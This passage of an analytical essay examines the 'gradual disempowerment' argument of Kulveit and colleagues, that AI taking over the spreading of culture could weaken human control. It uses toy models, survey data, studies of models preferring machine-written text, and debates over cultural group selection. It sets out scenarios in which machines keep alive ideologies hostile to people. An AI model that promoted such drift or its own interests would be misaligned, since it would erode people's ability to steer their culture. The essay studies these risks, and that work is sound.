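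Critch's own remedy is a kind of lobbying. He wants humanity to act as a special interest group competing with machines and achieve regulatory capture on its own behalf. It would do this by strengthening industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. These industries would have a commercial reason to press for laws that keep their customers alive. Another commenter asked how people could maintain such influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic or political power over machines. He therefore wants the industries that care for people to gain enough from AI, within about five years, to keep pace with industries that don't.

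## How AI could change which ideas spread

Most of the persuasion in Critch's stories comes from entities that want something, such as a DAO that seeks less regulation or a robot that argues for its rights. In their chapter on culture, Kulveit and colleagues describe a change that does not depend on deliberate persuasion. They treat ideas, practices, beliefs and values as cultural variants that compete to spread. Until now variants have spread only through people, which they argue has kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare. If machines can spread ideas too, an idea may no longer have to suit people to succeed.

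A cultural variant needs hosts, as a virus does. A method of preserving fish spreads partly because the people who use it eat well in winter and live to teach their children. A custom that ruins its hosts limits its own spread, because their community loses out to its neighbours and the custom disappears with it. Kulveit and colleagues call this check imperfect, and how often harmful cultures died out is open to dispute. Many variants spread through coercion or by exploiting people's weaknesses, though the harmful ones that last usually give their hosts something in return.

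People also steer culture on purpose (explicit alignment), through schools, criticism, content moderation and campaigns for particular values. Implicit alignment arises because ideas need people to hold and spread them, and it works whether or not anyone intends it. It is easy to overlook because every known culture has had it.

Earlier inventions changed how culture spread without removing the need for people. A printing press could make thousands of copies of a book, but people still had to write it, decide to print it and read it. AI systems can write a song, translate it and choose who hears it. They can also be its audience, as when an AI agent picks the music for a shop. In principle, an idea could pass through all these stages without reaching a person. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) distinguishes three roles in which AI replaces people: producing culture, selecting it, and talking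 with others as they work out what they believe. Sahoo considers the last replacement the most serious because those conversations tie culture to human experience.

### Why people would let AI in

Kulveit and colleagues name three pressures to adopt AI in cultural life. One is that AI can supply a version of the unlimited patience and affection that few people find in their friends, and can do so at any hour, along with tutoring, therapy and advice. In a survey for Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, a quarter of the British adults who used chatbots for advice or as someone to talk to said they did so because chatbots respond faster than friends do. AI-made stories and songs can likewise appeal to people without being better than the best human work, if they are cheap and tailored to the person who asked for them.

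Companionship is still a minority use of chatbots. In February 2026, 4 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Wider definitions can produce much larger figures. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, put the share at 27 per cent of adults who use the internet, but it also counted people who chatted with a language model to amuse themselves. Among these users, 59 per cent preferred talking to friends or family and 11 per cent preferred the AI.

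The subjects people discuss with AI companions may matter more for culture than the number of companions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* adds that 26 per cent of these users had explored their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with a chatbot, and 11 per cent had explored how to vote. People have usually taken such questions to relatives, friends or clergy. The figures don't show how many of these conversations replaced one with a person and how many would otherwise not have happened.

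Kulveit and colleagues also argue that societies lack "cultural antibodies" to new uses of AI, meaning the kind of wariness people learnt from bad experiences with spam, addictive feeds and online radicalisation. They expect convincing fakes, clever propaganda bots and enchanting digital partners to arrive before people have learnt to handle them. People who don't know the risks have less reason to avoid these products, though ignorance doesn't by itself make anyone want them. Some people are already wary. Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for social and mental health support. Ofcom found that 49 per cent of parents whose children use chatbots worry that their children may become lazy or rely on chatbots to think for them.

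Sahoo doubts that people will recognise the deeper cultural changes. They notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but they judge culture by standards they got from it, so a shift in values can feel like a change of mind. This is a real difficulty, though it would be decisive only if everybody changed together. Parents who dislike what their children pick up from a chatbot still hold older values and can object. Slow change is harder to notice, because each generation compares the present with its own youth.

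The third pressure is network effects. When much of a society's entertainment and conversation runs through AI, people who avoid it miss out on company and shared references. They might eventually need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Americans don't seem to feel this pressure yet. In Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 51 per cent of adults said they never use chatbots. Of those, 83 per cent gave lack of interest as a reason, and 67 per cent thought they were unlikely to start within a year. The pressure may reach younger people first, since only 34 per cent of adults under 30 never use chatbots, compared with 77 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

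Avoiding chatbots also gives people only limited protection from AI's influence. Someone who has never used one still reads articles that AI helped to write and watches videos that recommendation software chose. Pew Research Center asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots, and none concerned influence on their beliefs or values.

### What spreads, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two changes that AI could bring about. One is in which cultural variants succeed. Once AI systems create, pass on and choose variants, a variant gains an advantage if these systems can easily understand or transmit it, or if it benefits them. The systems' output also becomes training data for later systems, as happened with "Sydney", a volatile chatbot persona that became famous in 2023.

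AI could also speed up cultural change, because AI systems could generate and test many variants of an idea in the time people take to try one. Even if the variants that spread were still those that appealed most to people, culture could become more harmful. A faster search could find better ways to exploit human biases, more compelling conspiracy theories and more absolute moral creeds. The new ideas could displace customs that took centuries to balance competing needs, and people would have less time to develop resistance to harmful ones.

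If an AI system always made the choice a person would have made, it would prevent the first change but not the second. *Gradual Disempowerment* offers little evidence of how large either change would be, and the two need to be tested separately.

### Two recipes

A small model with invented numbers shows how a change in selection could work. Suppose two bread recipes compete. Bakers using recipe B knead the dough until it feels right, a skill they learn in person from an experienced baker. Recipe B makes the better bread, and people enjoy teaching it. Recipe X gives every quantity in grams and every time in minutes, so an AI assistant can repeat it perfectly to anyone who asks.

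Let $a$ be the share of transmission that machines carry out. Let $H$ be a recipe's success with people, meaning the average number of copies that each existing copy leaves after one round when people pass it on, and let $M$ be the same number for machines. In each round the recipe grows by a factor of

$$g = (1-a)H + aM.$$

Recipe B has $H = 1.2$ and $M = 1.0$, while X has $H = 1.0$ and $M = 1.3$. When people do all the teaching, B grows by 20 per cent a round and X doesn't grow at all. With machines involved, the growth factors are

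$$g_B = 1.2 - 0.2a, \qquad g_X = 1.0 + 0.3a,$$

so X grows faster than B once $a$ exceeds 0.4.

If $a$ is 0.6, B grows by 8 per cent a round and X by 18 per cent. Suppose X starts with 1 per cent of the total, or one copy for every 99 of B. That ratio rises by a factor of $1.18/1.08$, about 1.093, each round, and the two recipes draw level after

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.18/1.08)} \approx 52 \text{ rounds}.$$

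Recipe B, which makes the better bread, is in no danger of disappearing at this point. More people than ever are baking with it, although its share of all bread baked is shrinking.

A harmful variant can gain more from machines. Suppose a custom damages its followers so badly that its $H$ is 0.5, so it would halve every round if it depended on people alone. If its $M$ is 1.3, it grows whenever $a$ is above 0.625. The custom would then escape the limit that human hosts impose, but only if machines kept it going even as people abandoned it or suffered from it.

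The model leaves out several things that affect which ideas spread. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) describes the usual loop behind formal models, in which people vary in their traits, learn about one another's traits and adopt some of them. What they adopt may depend on payoffs, prestige or what most others do. If people mainly copied the majority, a recipe with 1 per cent of the total would struggle to spread even with help from machines. People also change what they pass on. For example, a baker might learn X from an assistant and then add the advice about how the dough should feel.

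No one has a good estimate of $a$ either, and it must vary widely from one part of culture to another. Software chooses much of what people see next in a video app, while people still learn how to behave at a funeral almost entirely from one another. To help with measurement, Sahoo proposes an index that would combine the share of popular works that people mainly created, the share of distribution decisions that people made, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and the diversity of what AI produces and selects.

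### Whether machines select what people like

The recipe model assumes that machine and human preferences are unrelated, which is the assumption most favourable to X. In real systems, the two are linked in several ways. Developers train language models on text people wrote and then on answers people approved of. Recommendation software learns from what people watch. People also choose among AI systems, so a music service whose software promoted songs nobody enjoyed would lose its customers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that human preferences therefore shape how machine behaviour evolves.

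The model can include this link through a parameter $r$, the extent to which machine selection follows people. Each recipe's success with machines then becomes $rH + (1-r)M$, and X overtakes B at a machine share of $0.4/(1-r)$.

| How far machine selection follows people ($r$) | Machine share above which X grows faster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 (the recipes only tie) |
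| above 0.60 | none |

B can keep its lead even if machine selection only partly follows people's. With these numbers, X never overtakes B if a little more than 60 per cent of machine selection follows people, even when machines carry out all the transmission. If the link is weaker, X can win, but it needs a larger machine share than it would if machine selection didn't follow people at all.

Experiments show that models and people can differ considerably, at least in how they respond to style. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), including Kulveit, asked language models to choose between items based on written pitches. On average, models chose the items pitched by a language model more often than human judges did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data, which cover 109 products, about 100 research papers and 250 films. Five models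 each chose between a person's and a model's description of the same item. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 per cent of the time, whereas people picked them 36 per cent of the time.

If people choose the machine-written description 36 per cent of the time and models choose it 77 per cent of the time, it is chosen more than half the time overall once models make about 34 per cent of the choices. If models chose it 95 per cent of the time, they would need to make only about 24 per cent of the choices. A business whose customers increasingly sent AI agents to shop for them would have good reason to let a model write its descriptions, even though human customers liked them less.

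Żatuchin also tested whether each model favoured its own writing. Across the three collections, a model chose its own text about 2 percentage points more often than the other comparisons would predict, which is indistinguishable from zero. This makes the difference between people and machines more important for culture. If every model favoured only itself, systems from rival companies would favour different texts, but if they share a preference, their choices reinforce one another and a writer can appeal to all of them with the same text.

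The experiment's most important limitation, however, is that both descriptions presented the same product, so it shows that models favour certain wording but not that they favour certain beliefs. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier. In half of the test runs with a recorded order, the order of the two descriptions decided at least 40 per cent of the choices. Each pair appeared in both orders, so this effect should push the results towards an even split and may hide some of the difference. Żatuchin also declares a business interest, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

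Earlier research found that dense retrievers, search programs that match a question to documents by meaning instead of by shared words, rank machine-written passages above human ones that say the same thing. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributes this to the programs overrating text that a language model finds easy to predict. If so, this would be a clear case of ideas gaining an advantage because machines can easily understand them. But Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found little support for this explanation when they measured predictability within the search programs themselves.

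Xion and Nejdl instead traced the preference for machine text to training. Before the usual final training stage, the programs showed no consistent preference, and one called Contriever favoured human text in both test collections. After training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions and passages, Contriever favoured machine text in both. Its score for scientific claims fell from 19.9 to −25.5, on a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for human text. Training on machine-written passages also produced a marked preference for machine text.

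This finding supports both sides of the argument. A preference that comes from training isn't inevitable, and developers could correct it. *Perplexity Trap* includes a correction whose strength a search company could adjust, though it warns that readers may sometimes be better off with the machine-written version when that version is more coherent. On the other hand, MS MARCO dates from years before chatbots became common, so training on material from the human web evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will select what people would. As more of the web becomes machine-written, the link to human taste could weaken further unless someone maintains it.

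### When machines know what people like

Speed would still be a problem even if the link were perfect. In the recipe model, $a$ and $M$ determine which variant wins, while the length of a round determines how soon. X needs 52 rounds to draw level with B, which takes 52 years if a round lasts a year but only one year if it lasts a week. If people take five years to see what is happening and start to resist, X would by then have grown from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent of the total with yearly rounds, but to almost all of it with weekly rounds.

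Faster machines can also increase the machine share of transmissions. Suppose machines carry out one in five transmissions and then become ten times as fast, while people stay at the same speed. The machine share rises from 20 to about 71 per cent, well past the point where X overtakes B.

If machine selection followed people exactly, X would always lose to B. But $H$ measures how well a variant spreads among people, not how much good it does them. A conspiracy theory that flatters its believers or a diet that doesn't work may have a high $H$. A system that accurately predicts what people will like can test thousands of versions of either without showing any to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues' program for picking persuasive replies was a simple version of such a system, although the leading commercial models gained little from it. The more closely a system tracks human taste, the better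 it can find versions that will spread. Training on human approval may therefore weaken the first change while making the second easier.

It isn't clear how much AI can speed up cultural change. People have limited time to read, watch and talk, and they may need years to take up a new religion or moral code. An AI system that invents a thousand creeds a week cannot make anyone learn them all, but it can discard all but the most appealing one before people hear of any.

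Some theorists expect AI to slow culture down. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) uses a simulation of cumulative culture, in which people build on what others have learnt. If AI makes people's ideas more alike, there is less variety to build on, and improvement slows. The paper acknowledges that this kind of model has little direct empirical support, and that it didn't simulate people also learning faster with AI. Both predictions could be right, since styles, slogans and rumours could change faster than ever while the knowledge that people hand down improves more slowly.

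### Drift that nobody directs

This can happen without anyone planning it and without any AI system having a motive for it. An assistant that passes on the recipe in grams may only be answering a question about bread. The two recipes in the model compete even if every baker, programmer and AI system involved is trying to help.

AI could also spread ideas that benefit AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for advice about investments, studies, careers and new businesses. Most of the lists of recommendations included AI, and those that did usually ranked it first. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent. The models may have picked up this bias from enthusiasm for AI in their training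 data. Even so, if enough students and investors follow such advice, AI will receive more talent and money, and people will write more enthusiastic text about AI, which the next models will learn from.

A law that makes publishers disclose their funders would do little here, because nobody has paid for the drift across a million ordinary answers. Accurate communication would help with the inflated salaries, because they are mistakes that someone can check. It would not help people choose between the two recipes, since neither contains a false statement, or between a tidy moral rule that an assistant can easily state and the tact people learn by watching a considerate friend. Most of the cultural mechanism would therefore still operate even if every communication channel were accurate and open. The mechanism would fail if culture stayed as responsive to people as it is today, because it depends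 on that responsiveness changing.

### Where it could end

The milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe is relative disempowerment, in which human culture flourishes but matters less and less. They compare its position to that of Indigenous cultures in North America today. In this scenario, AI systems produce most entertainment and educational material, still mainly for people, and decide what each person sees. Human artists serve niche markets or direct machines that do the detailed work. Some work mostly to appeal to AI audiences, as video makers already tailor their videos to recommendation algorithms. AI companions replace many human colleagues, advisers, therapists and partners.

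Kulveit and his co-authors don't regard this as obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer culture away from harmful ideologies and addictive material. That could happen even if machines selected exactly what people enjoy. People could become an audience whose reactions software predicts, with few of them creating or arguing about what the rest will see. Their tastes would still give them some influence, but less than they would have if they could propose something else.

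Absolute disempowerment takes two forms in their account. In one, culture develops beyond human understanding and people no longer benefit from it. This requires machines to favor different ideas from the ones people like, presumably because machines have become most of the audience and produce most of the culture. Yet an incomprehensible machine culture would not by itself deprive anyone of food or freedom. People might live comfortably beside it, as most do beside advanced mathematics, unless the machines also controlled things people need.

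In the other form, culture becomes actively hostile to people. AI systems spread ideologies that can survive without human believers, so harming their human followers no longer limits their spread. People become a resource in conflicts between networks of machines that they barely understand, or passive consumers of content far more compelling than today's social media. A fast search for whatever captures human attention could produce that content even if machines selected exactly what people like. But for an ideology to outlive its human believers, machines would have to keep transmitting it for some reason other than human taste.

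## Whether culture was ever held in check by human survival

An ideology that outlives its human believers would be a new danger only if ideologies used to depend on their believers' survival. Kulveit and colleagues think they did, because communities with very harmful customs tended to lose out to their neighbours, and no ideology could last without enough living people to keep it going. The claim about communities comes from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, who since the 1980s have treated culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. If that claim is wrong, or if harmful customs died out very slowly, machines that spread ideas would remove less protection than the argument suggests.

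### Selection within groups and between them

A custom of ruinously expensive funerals can spread through a village because no family wants to look stingy when a parent dies. But a village that sells its seed corn to pay for funerals goes hungry in spring, and fewer of its children survive than in a neighbouring village without the custom. Selection between groups therefore works against a custom that selection between individuals favours.

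The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s, adds the two effects together:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar p = \operatorname{Cov}(w_g, p_g) + \mathbb{E}[w_g\,\Delta p_g].$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of people in group $g$ who follow the custom, and $w_g$ is the group's growth, the number of people it has after one generation for each person it had before. A bar marks the average for the whole population, and $\Delta$ marks a change over the generation. The left side is the change in the custom's overall share, multiplied by the population's growth. The covariance measures selection between groups, and is negative if groups with a larger share of followers grow less. The last term is the average change in the share within groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more.

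Suppose two villages have 100 people each, and 80 people in the first and 20 in the second follow the custom. A generation later the first village has 90 people and the second has 110, so the covariance is −0.03. If imitation has also raised the custom's share by 10 percentage points in each village, the last term is 0.10. The overall share then rises from 50 to 57 per cent, even though the custom causes deaths. It would fall only if imitation added fewer than 3 points a generation.

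The equation is a method of accounting, and it yields no predictions until someone supplies the numbers. Many biologists prefer a method that attributes everything to individuals and their relatives. In the critical review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) treats the two methods as different perspectives on the same process, though theorists dispute how far they are equivalent. When the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that natural selection needs no new "level of selection", the anthropologist Joseph Henrich replied that equivalent methods are not equally useful for every problem. The argument made by Kulveit and his co-authors depends on how large the two terms have been.

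### Boyd and Richerson's case

Group selection has only a weak effect on genes because people move and marry between groups, which soon makes the groups genetically alike. Groups can still remain culturally different if newcomers adopt local ways. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) write in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that newcomers might do so because people tend to copy the majority and because groups punish those who break their rules.

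The size of the differences between groups matters a great deal. Let $F$ be the share of all variation in a custom that lies between groups. Let $c$ be the custom's advantage within a group, and let $b$ be the harm to a group's success as the custom goes from no followers to universal acceptance. The Price equation then implies that selection between groups can reduce the custom's share only if

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1-F}{F}.$$

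ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes a field study of four ethnolinguistic groups in Kenya. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the cultural variation lay between competing groups, compared with typically less than 1 per cent of genetic variation. At those levels, selection between groups would remove a harmful cultural trait only if its harm to the group were more than four to nine times its advantage within the group. For a genetic trait, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the advantage. The study also found that people felt obliged to cooperate with strangers who shared their values and norms, as the theory of cultural group selection predicts. Large cultural differences make selection between groups possible, but they don't show that it happened.

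A better-documented case is the expansion of the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people in southern Sudan. Their bridewealth customs helped them maintain larger tribal systems than the neighbouring Dinka, so they could field larger forces. During the 19th and early 20th centuries they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense, and many Dinka survived and became Nuer. Richerson and colleagues point out that this kind of assimilation would undermine selection on genes, because the losers bring their genes with them, but a culture can disappear even when most of its people survive.

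The same theory explains how harmful customs spread. A gene that stops its bearers from having children disappears with them, because children get their genes from nobody else. Children also learn from teachers, priests and friends. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, lasted for more than two centuries by converting adults and taking in orphans. (Celibacy is a cost to a lineage, and not necessarily to the person who chooses it.)

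Suppose a new way of life halves the number of children its followers raise but makes them one and a half times as influential as teachers. If people learn a share $v$ of such things from their parents, each follower leaves about

$$0.5v + 1.5(1-v)$$

followers in the next generation. This exceeds 1 whenever $v$ is below one half. Richerson and colleagues accept that copying peers can favour "pathogenic cultural variants" for this reason. An AI tutor is nobody's parent, so a society that learnt mainly from AI would take further a change that schools and printing had already begun.

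Some sociobiologists thought that genes would keep culture from becoming harmful. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, describes their argument that if culture tended to reduce people's reproductive success, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for it. At most, this implies that learning from others increased reproductive success on average in the past. That is compatible with many harmful customs, and selection on genes is even slower than selection on groups.

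### How long the check took

The best-known estimates of how often groups disappeared come from New Guinea. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson compiled them in 1995 from ethnographers' accounts of warfare between clans. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. At the median rate, half of all clans would disappear in about 95 years.

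Many of those clans may simply have been small or unlucky, so the evidence needed is how much more often clans with a harmful custom failed. Soltis and colleagues calculated that a custom that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A rough calculation suggests that a harmful custom would take a similar time to become rare. Suppose the custom raises a clan's risk of disappearing from 16.7 to 25 per cent a generation, and the surviving clans replace the lost ones in proportion to their numbers. If half the clans follow the custom at first, the share falls to a tenth after about 520 years and to 1 per cent after about 1,100 years.

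Clan extinctions in New Guinea may overstate how often cultures died out. Turchin argues that the clans who fought one another generally belonged to the same ethnolinguistic group, so a clan could vanish while its culture survived. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely died out there. He thinks competition between cultures was much stronger on the Eurasian steppe, where one language after another spread across thousands of kilometres. Richerson and colleagues also concede that the New Guinea records contain little information about the winning clans' customs.

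The process is also weaker when groups fight mainly with their neighbours. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, a review of theories of cooperation, mentions a "cancellation effect" between groups that makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible. If neighbouring groups resemble one another, a cooperative group mostly competes with other cooperative groups and gains less from cooperating. By the same reasoning, a group with a harmful custom may survive because its rivals have the custom too.

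The check on culture was also brutal. Turchin cites an estimate that 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga, a New Guinea people, died of war-related causes. Customs that help a group win wars, such as strict obedience, may do little for the people who live under them. Kulveit and colleagues expect survival and welfare to overlap without being the same, as they do in animals, which usually need to be healthy and well fed to reproduce.

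A process that takes centuries does almost nothing for anyone within their own lifetime and matters little to a forecast about the next few decades. If a culture turned harmful in 2030, competition like that in New Guinea might not remove it before 2500, with or without AI. Extreme cases can end much sooner. The Khmer Rouge killed perhaps a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years before a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power. Their cruelty at home was not the only reason for their defeat, since they had attacked a stronger neighbour, but it is unlikely to have helped them defend the country.

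If Boyd and Richerson are right, replacing human minds with machines in the transmission of culture would weaken a slow limit on customs that ruin whole communities. The limit would disappear entirely only if machines could keep a custom going after the community had failed, or spread it faster than communities fail.

### Harmful customs that lasted

If human survival checks culture only slowly and partially, many harmful customs should last a long time. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that they do, and that societies often keep practices that damage their members' health or happiness and sometimes endanger the society itself. He was disputing a common assumption among his colleagues that any long-lived custom must serve a useful purpose.

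A group can survive a harmful custom by shifting part of the harm onto its neighbours. The fertility rituals of the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea seem to have left many women infertile, and the Marind made up their numbers by raiding other peoples and taking children. Selection between groups therefore did not protect them from their own custom.

Foot-binding lasted for most of a thousand years in China, one of the most successful civilisations in history. It crippled women without threatening the society's survival. When it collapsed in the early 20th century, no rival group had displaced the people who practised it. Reformers campaigned against it, and families joined associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. People ended it on purpose, which Kulveit and colleagues would call explicit alignment.

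Edgerton's evidence leaves out many societies that died out, because anthropologists can visit only societies that still exist and historians mostly study those that left records. The worst customs may have destroyed their followers before anyone could describe them, so a list of survivors cannot show that no limit existed. It does show that any limit allowed a great deal of suffering. It is also unclear whose standards to use, since culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, but think one can still compare how well people fare under different cultures. A custom that cripples people's feet is easy to judge as harmful.

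In Edgerton's cases, the need to survive never held culture in check, so machines could not remove that check. Reformers ended foot-binding by persuading families through argument and example, and machines might weaken this means of reform if they took over enough of that persuasion.

### People who judge customs for themselves

Critics of cultural group selection agree that groups compete. Smith says there is "irrefutable" evidence that larger, better-organised groups with better technology have displaced smaller ones, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. But he finds the evidence for widespread conformism rather weak, and he doubts that blind conformity kept groups different enough for selection to work as Boyd and Richerson described. In economic games, people tended to copy whoever earned the most, which often reduced cooperation because the highest earners were the most selfish.

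He also warns against taking a group's stated norms as a description of what its members do. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from richer neighbours, but parents invest more in daughters. This makes sense because their sons are too poor to compete well for wives. People can apparently go on professing a norm while ignoring it when it doesn't suit them.

Fieldwork elsewhere has supported the theory less than the study in Kenya did. Gomila's *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* reports evidence from two highly multi-ethnic regions that did not corroborate two of the theory's central predictions. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* criticizes the theory on different grounds, arguing that modest punishment of free riders may be enough to sustain cooperation in a group, without competition between groups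 to select the cooperative ones.

On these accounts, people keep culture in check largely by acting in their own interests. When they notice that a custom is hurting them, they abandon it, change it or leave. This can happen within a lifetime, so it protects people far better than a process that works only when their clan fails. But it protects some people more than others. Glowacki (2017) proposes that social rules reflect the relative power of competing parties to enforce them, which would explain why a rule can persist when it hurts only the weak. Some customs also trap people who would like to abandon them. A Chinese mother who remembered the pain of having her own feet bound might still have bound her daughter's, because refusing could have made it harder for the girl to marry.

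On this account, replacing people with AI systems in passing on culture would do more damage than on Boyd and Richerson's, and do it sooner. Until now, most people who passed on a diet or a way of raising children had lived with something like it. An AI system that recommends a bad diet doesn't suffer the effects, though it may still learn of the harm if people complain or stop asking for its advice. How much is lost therefore depends on how well people's experience gets back to the system.

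### How minds reshape ideas

Cultural attraction theory, begun by the anthropologist Dan Sperber and developed by Olivier Morin and Alberto Acerbi, offers a different explanation of why traditions last. In their view, people rarely copy an idea exactly. They see or hear part of it and reconstruct the rest from what they already know and find natural. If many people reconstruct it in similar ways, their versions converge on certain forms, which the theory calls attractors. A joke, for example, can survive many bad retellings because listeners can work out how it should go.

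A simple model shows the difference from selection. Suppose a ballad has $x$ lines, and each retelling moves it a fraction $k$ of the way towards the length $A$ that singers find natural:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + k(A - x).$$

If $k$ is 0.2, only about a tenth of the original distance from $A$ remains after ten retellings. Versions move toward $A$ even if no singer dies and no version outcompetes another.

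Now let machines do a share $a$ of the retelling, with their own natural length $A_m$ and strength $k_m$, while people have $A_h$ and $k_h$. Over a long period, the average length settles at

$$x^* = \frac{(1-a)k_hA_h + ak_mA_m}{(1-a)k_h + ak_m}.$$

If a machine repeats every ballad perfectly, $k_m = 0$ and the formula gives $A_h$. Perfect copying therefore slows the return to the human form but doesn't change that form, as long as people still do some of the singing. If a machine instead reshaped ballads as strongly as people do, but towards 400 lines rather than 40, and did half the retelling, the average would be 220 lines. Few people could remember a ballad that long, so most would need the machine to sing it for them.

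On this theory, the human mind is the safeguard, and it works at every retelling instead of over centuries. It keeps culture intelligible and memorable, but it does not filter out harmful ideas that people find natural. Bloodletting appeared in many societies that had little contact with one another, and Hélène Miton and colleagues argued in 2015 that it spread because it fits widespread intuitions about illness. Acerbi similarly argues that false stories online often succeed because they appeal to ordinary human interests such as threats and disgust. Machines with different intuitions might be better than people at dropping some of these ideas.

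If human minds were replaced, culture would therefore no longer have to make sense to people. It could move beyond human understanding, one of the two extreme outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if competition between groups had not failed. But a system that learnt from human writing might reconstruct ideas much as people do, and only experiments can settle how similar its reconstructions are to theirs.

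### A check that weakened before AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that selection between cultures was once strong and has mostly stopped. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* outlines a talk he gave in 2024. He considers selection between species more important for adaptation than selection within them, and argues that the same holds for cultures. Over the past couple of centuries, the number of cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have become rarer. Most cultural change now happens inside a few very large cultures that face little danger of dying out.

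Hanson describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Activists still change that culture quickly, but hardly anything tests whether their changes help it survive. He calls the result cultural drift. The main test left is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have much effect.

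Languages give Hanson's argument mixed support. People may have spoken 12,000 to 20,000 languages before farming spread, compared with about 6,000 today, of which roughly half are endangered. Variety has certainly fallen, but cultures, or at least languages, are still dying in large numbers, which is evidence against the idea that cultures now hardly ever die. Hanson could answer that a small language usually disappears because its speakers' children find another one more useful, so its loss is no evidence of whether the speakers' customs were harmful.

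His standard also differs from human welfare, because he calls a culture adaptive if it helps a lineage last. His main worry is low birth rates. In *Our Big Oops*, he answers the possible objection that people may care about other things by saying that "maladaptive lineages go away", and their other goals disappear with them. He expects fast-growing groups to replace today's world culture, as Christians took over the Roman Empire, and then to become rich, peaceful and subject to drift themselves.

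If Hanson is right, the check had almost disappeared already, so AI would remove very little of it. The past two centuries would then show how human culture fares without it. Over that time, governments abolished legal slavery almost everywhere, and life expectancy more than doubled. Totalitarian movements also killed tens of millions of people, and Hanson would add that the harm from cultural drift is still to come. Still, the improvement suggests that people's judgement and deliberate reform have protected them better than the threat of their culture's extinction. Machine transmission of culture could weaken these safeguards, which are not part of Hanson's argument.

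### An ideology still needs someone alive

The historical claim therefore looks weak as an explanation of what has kept culture tolerable, but Kulveit and colleagues don't need most of it. Their account of relative disempowerment doesn't require that harmful cultures ever died out. For the hostile culture of absolute disempowerment, they rely on the simpler claim that an ideology needs enough living people to support it.

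That claim holds even if group selection never mattered. An ideology disappears if its followers die or leave before recruiting an average of one replacement each. This can happen without conquest or a more successful rival group. The limit is weak, though. A movement can kill most of its followers and continue if the survivors recruit fast enough, just as a deadly virus can persist if its victims infect others first. It can also kill any number of outsiders, as long as enough believers remain.

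Writing already allows a doctrine to outlast its believers to a limited extent. A library can preserve the doctrine of an extinct sect for centuries, and a reader may one day revive it. AI systems might also seek converts, pay them, punish those who leave and act on the doctrine themselves, none of which a book can do. An ideology could then stay active after its last human believer had died or left, which has never been possible before.

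As long as a harmful ideology needs people to grow food, fight wars or run power stations, those people can bring it down by dying, fleeing or refusing to work. This last limit on harmful culture disappears only once machines can do that work and also spread the ideology.

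## What is known about machine culture so far

Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, define their subject as culture that machines mediate or generate. The definition covers a song that a model composed, and also an old folk song that reached a listener because recommendation software picked it. (*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, from 2026, uses the same phrase more narrowly, for regularities in what language models write.)

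"Machine Culture" sorts the effects of machines by the three processes that make culture evolve. Variation is the supply of different ideas and practices, and an image generator adds to it. Transmission is how an idea passes to others, as when a chatbot explains long division. Selection makes some ideas more common than others, and machines take part in it whenever they rank or recommend. The framework makes few firm predictions. The paper describes its list of possible effects as tentative, and some of them are opposites. For example, machines might crowd people out of creative work or help more of them take part.

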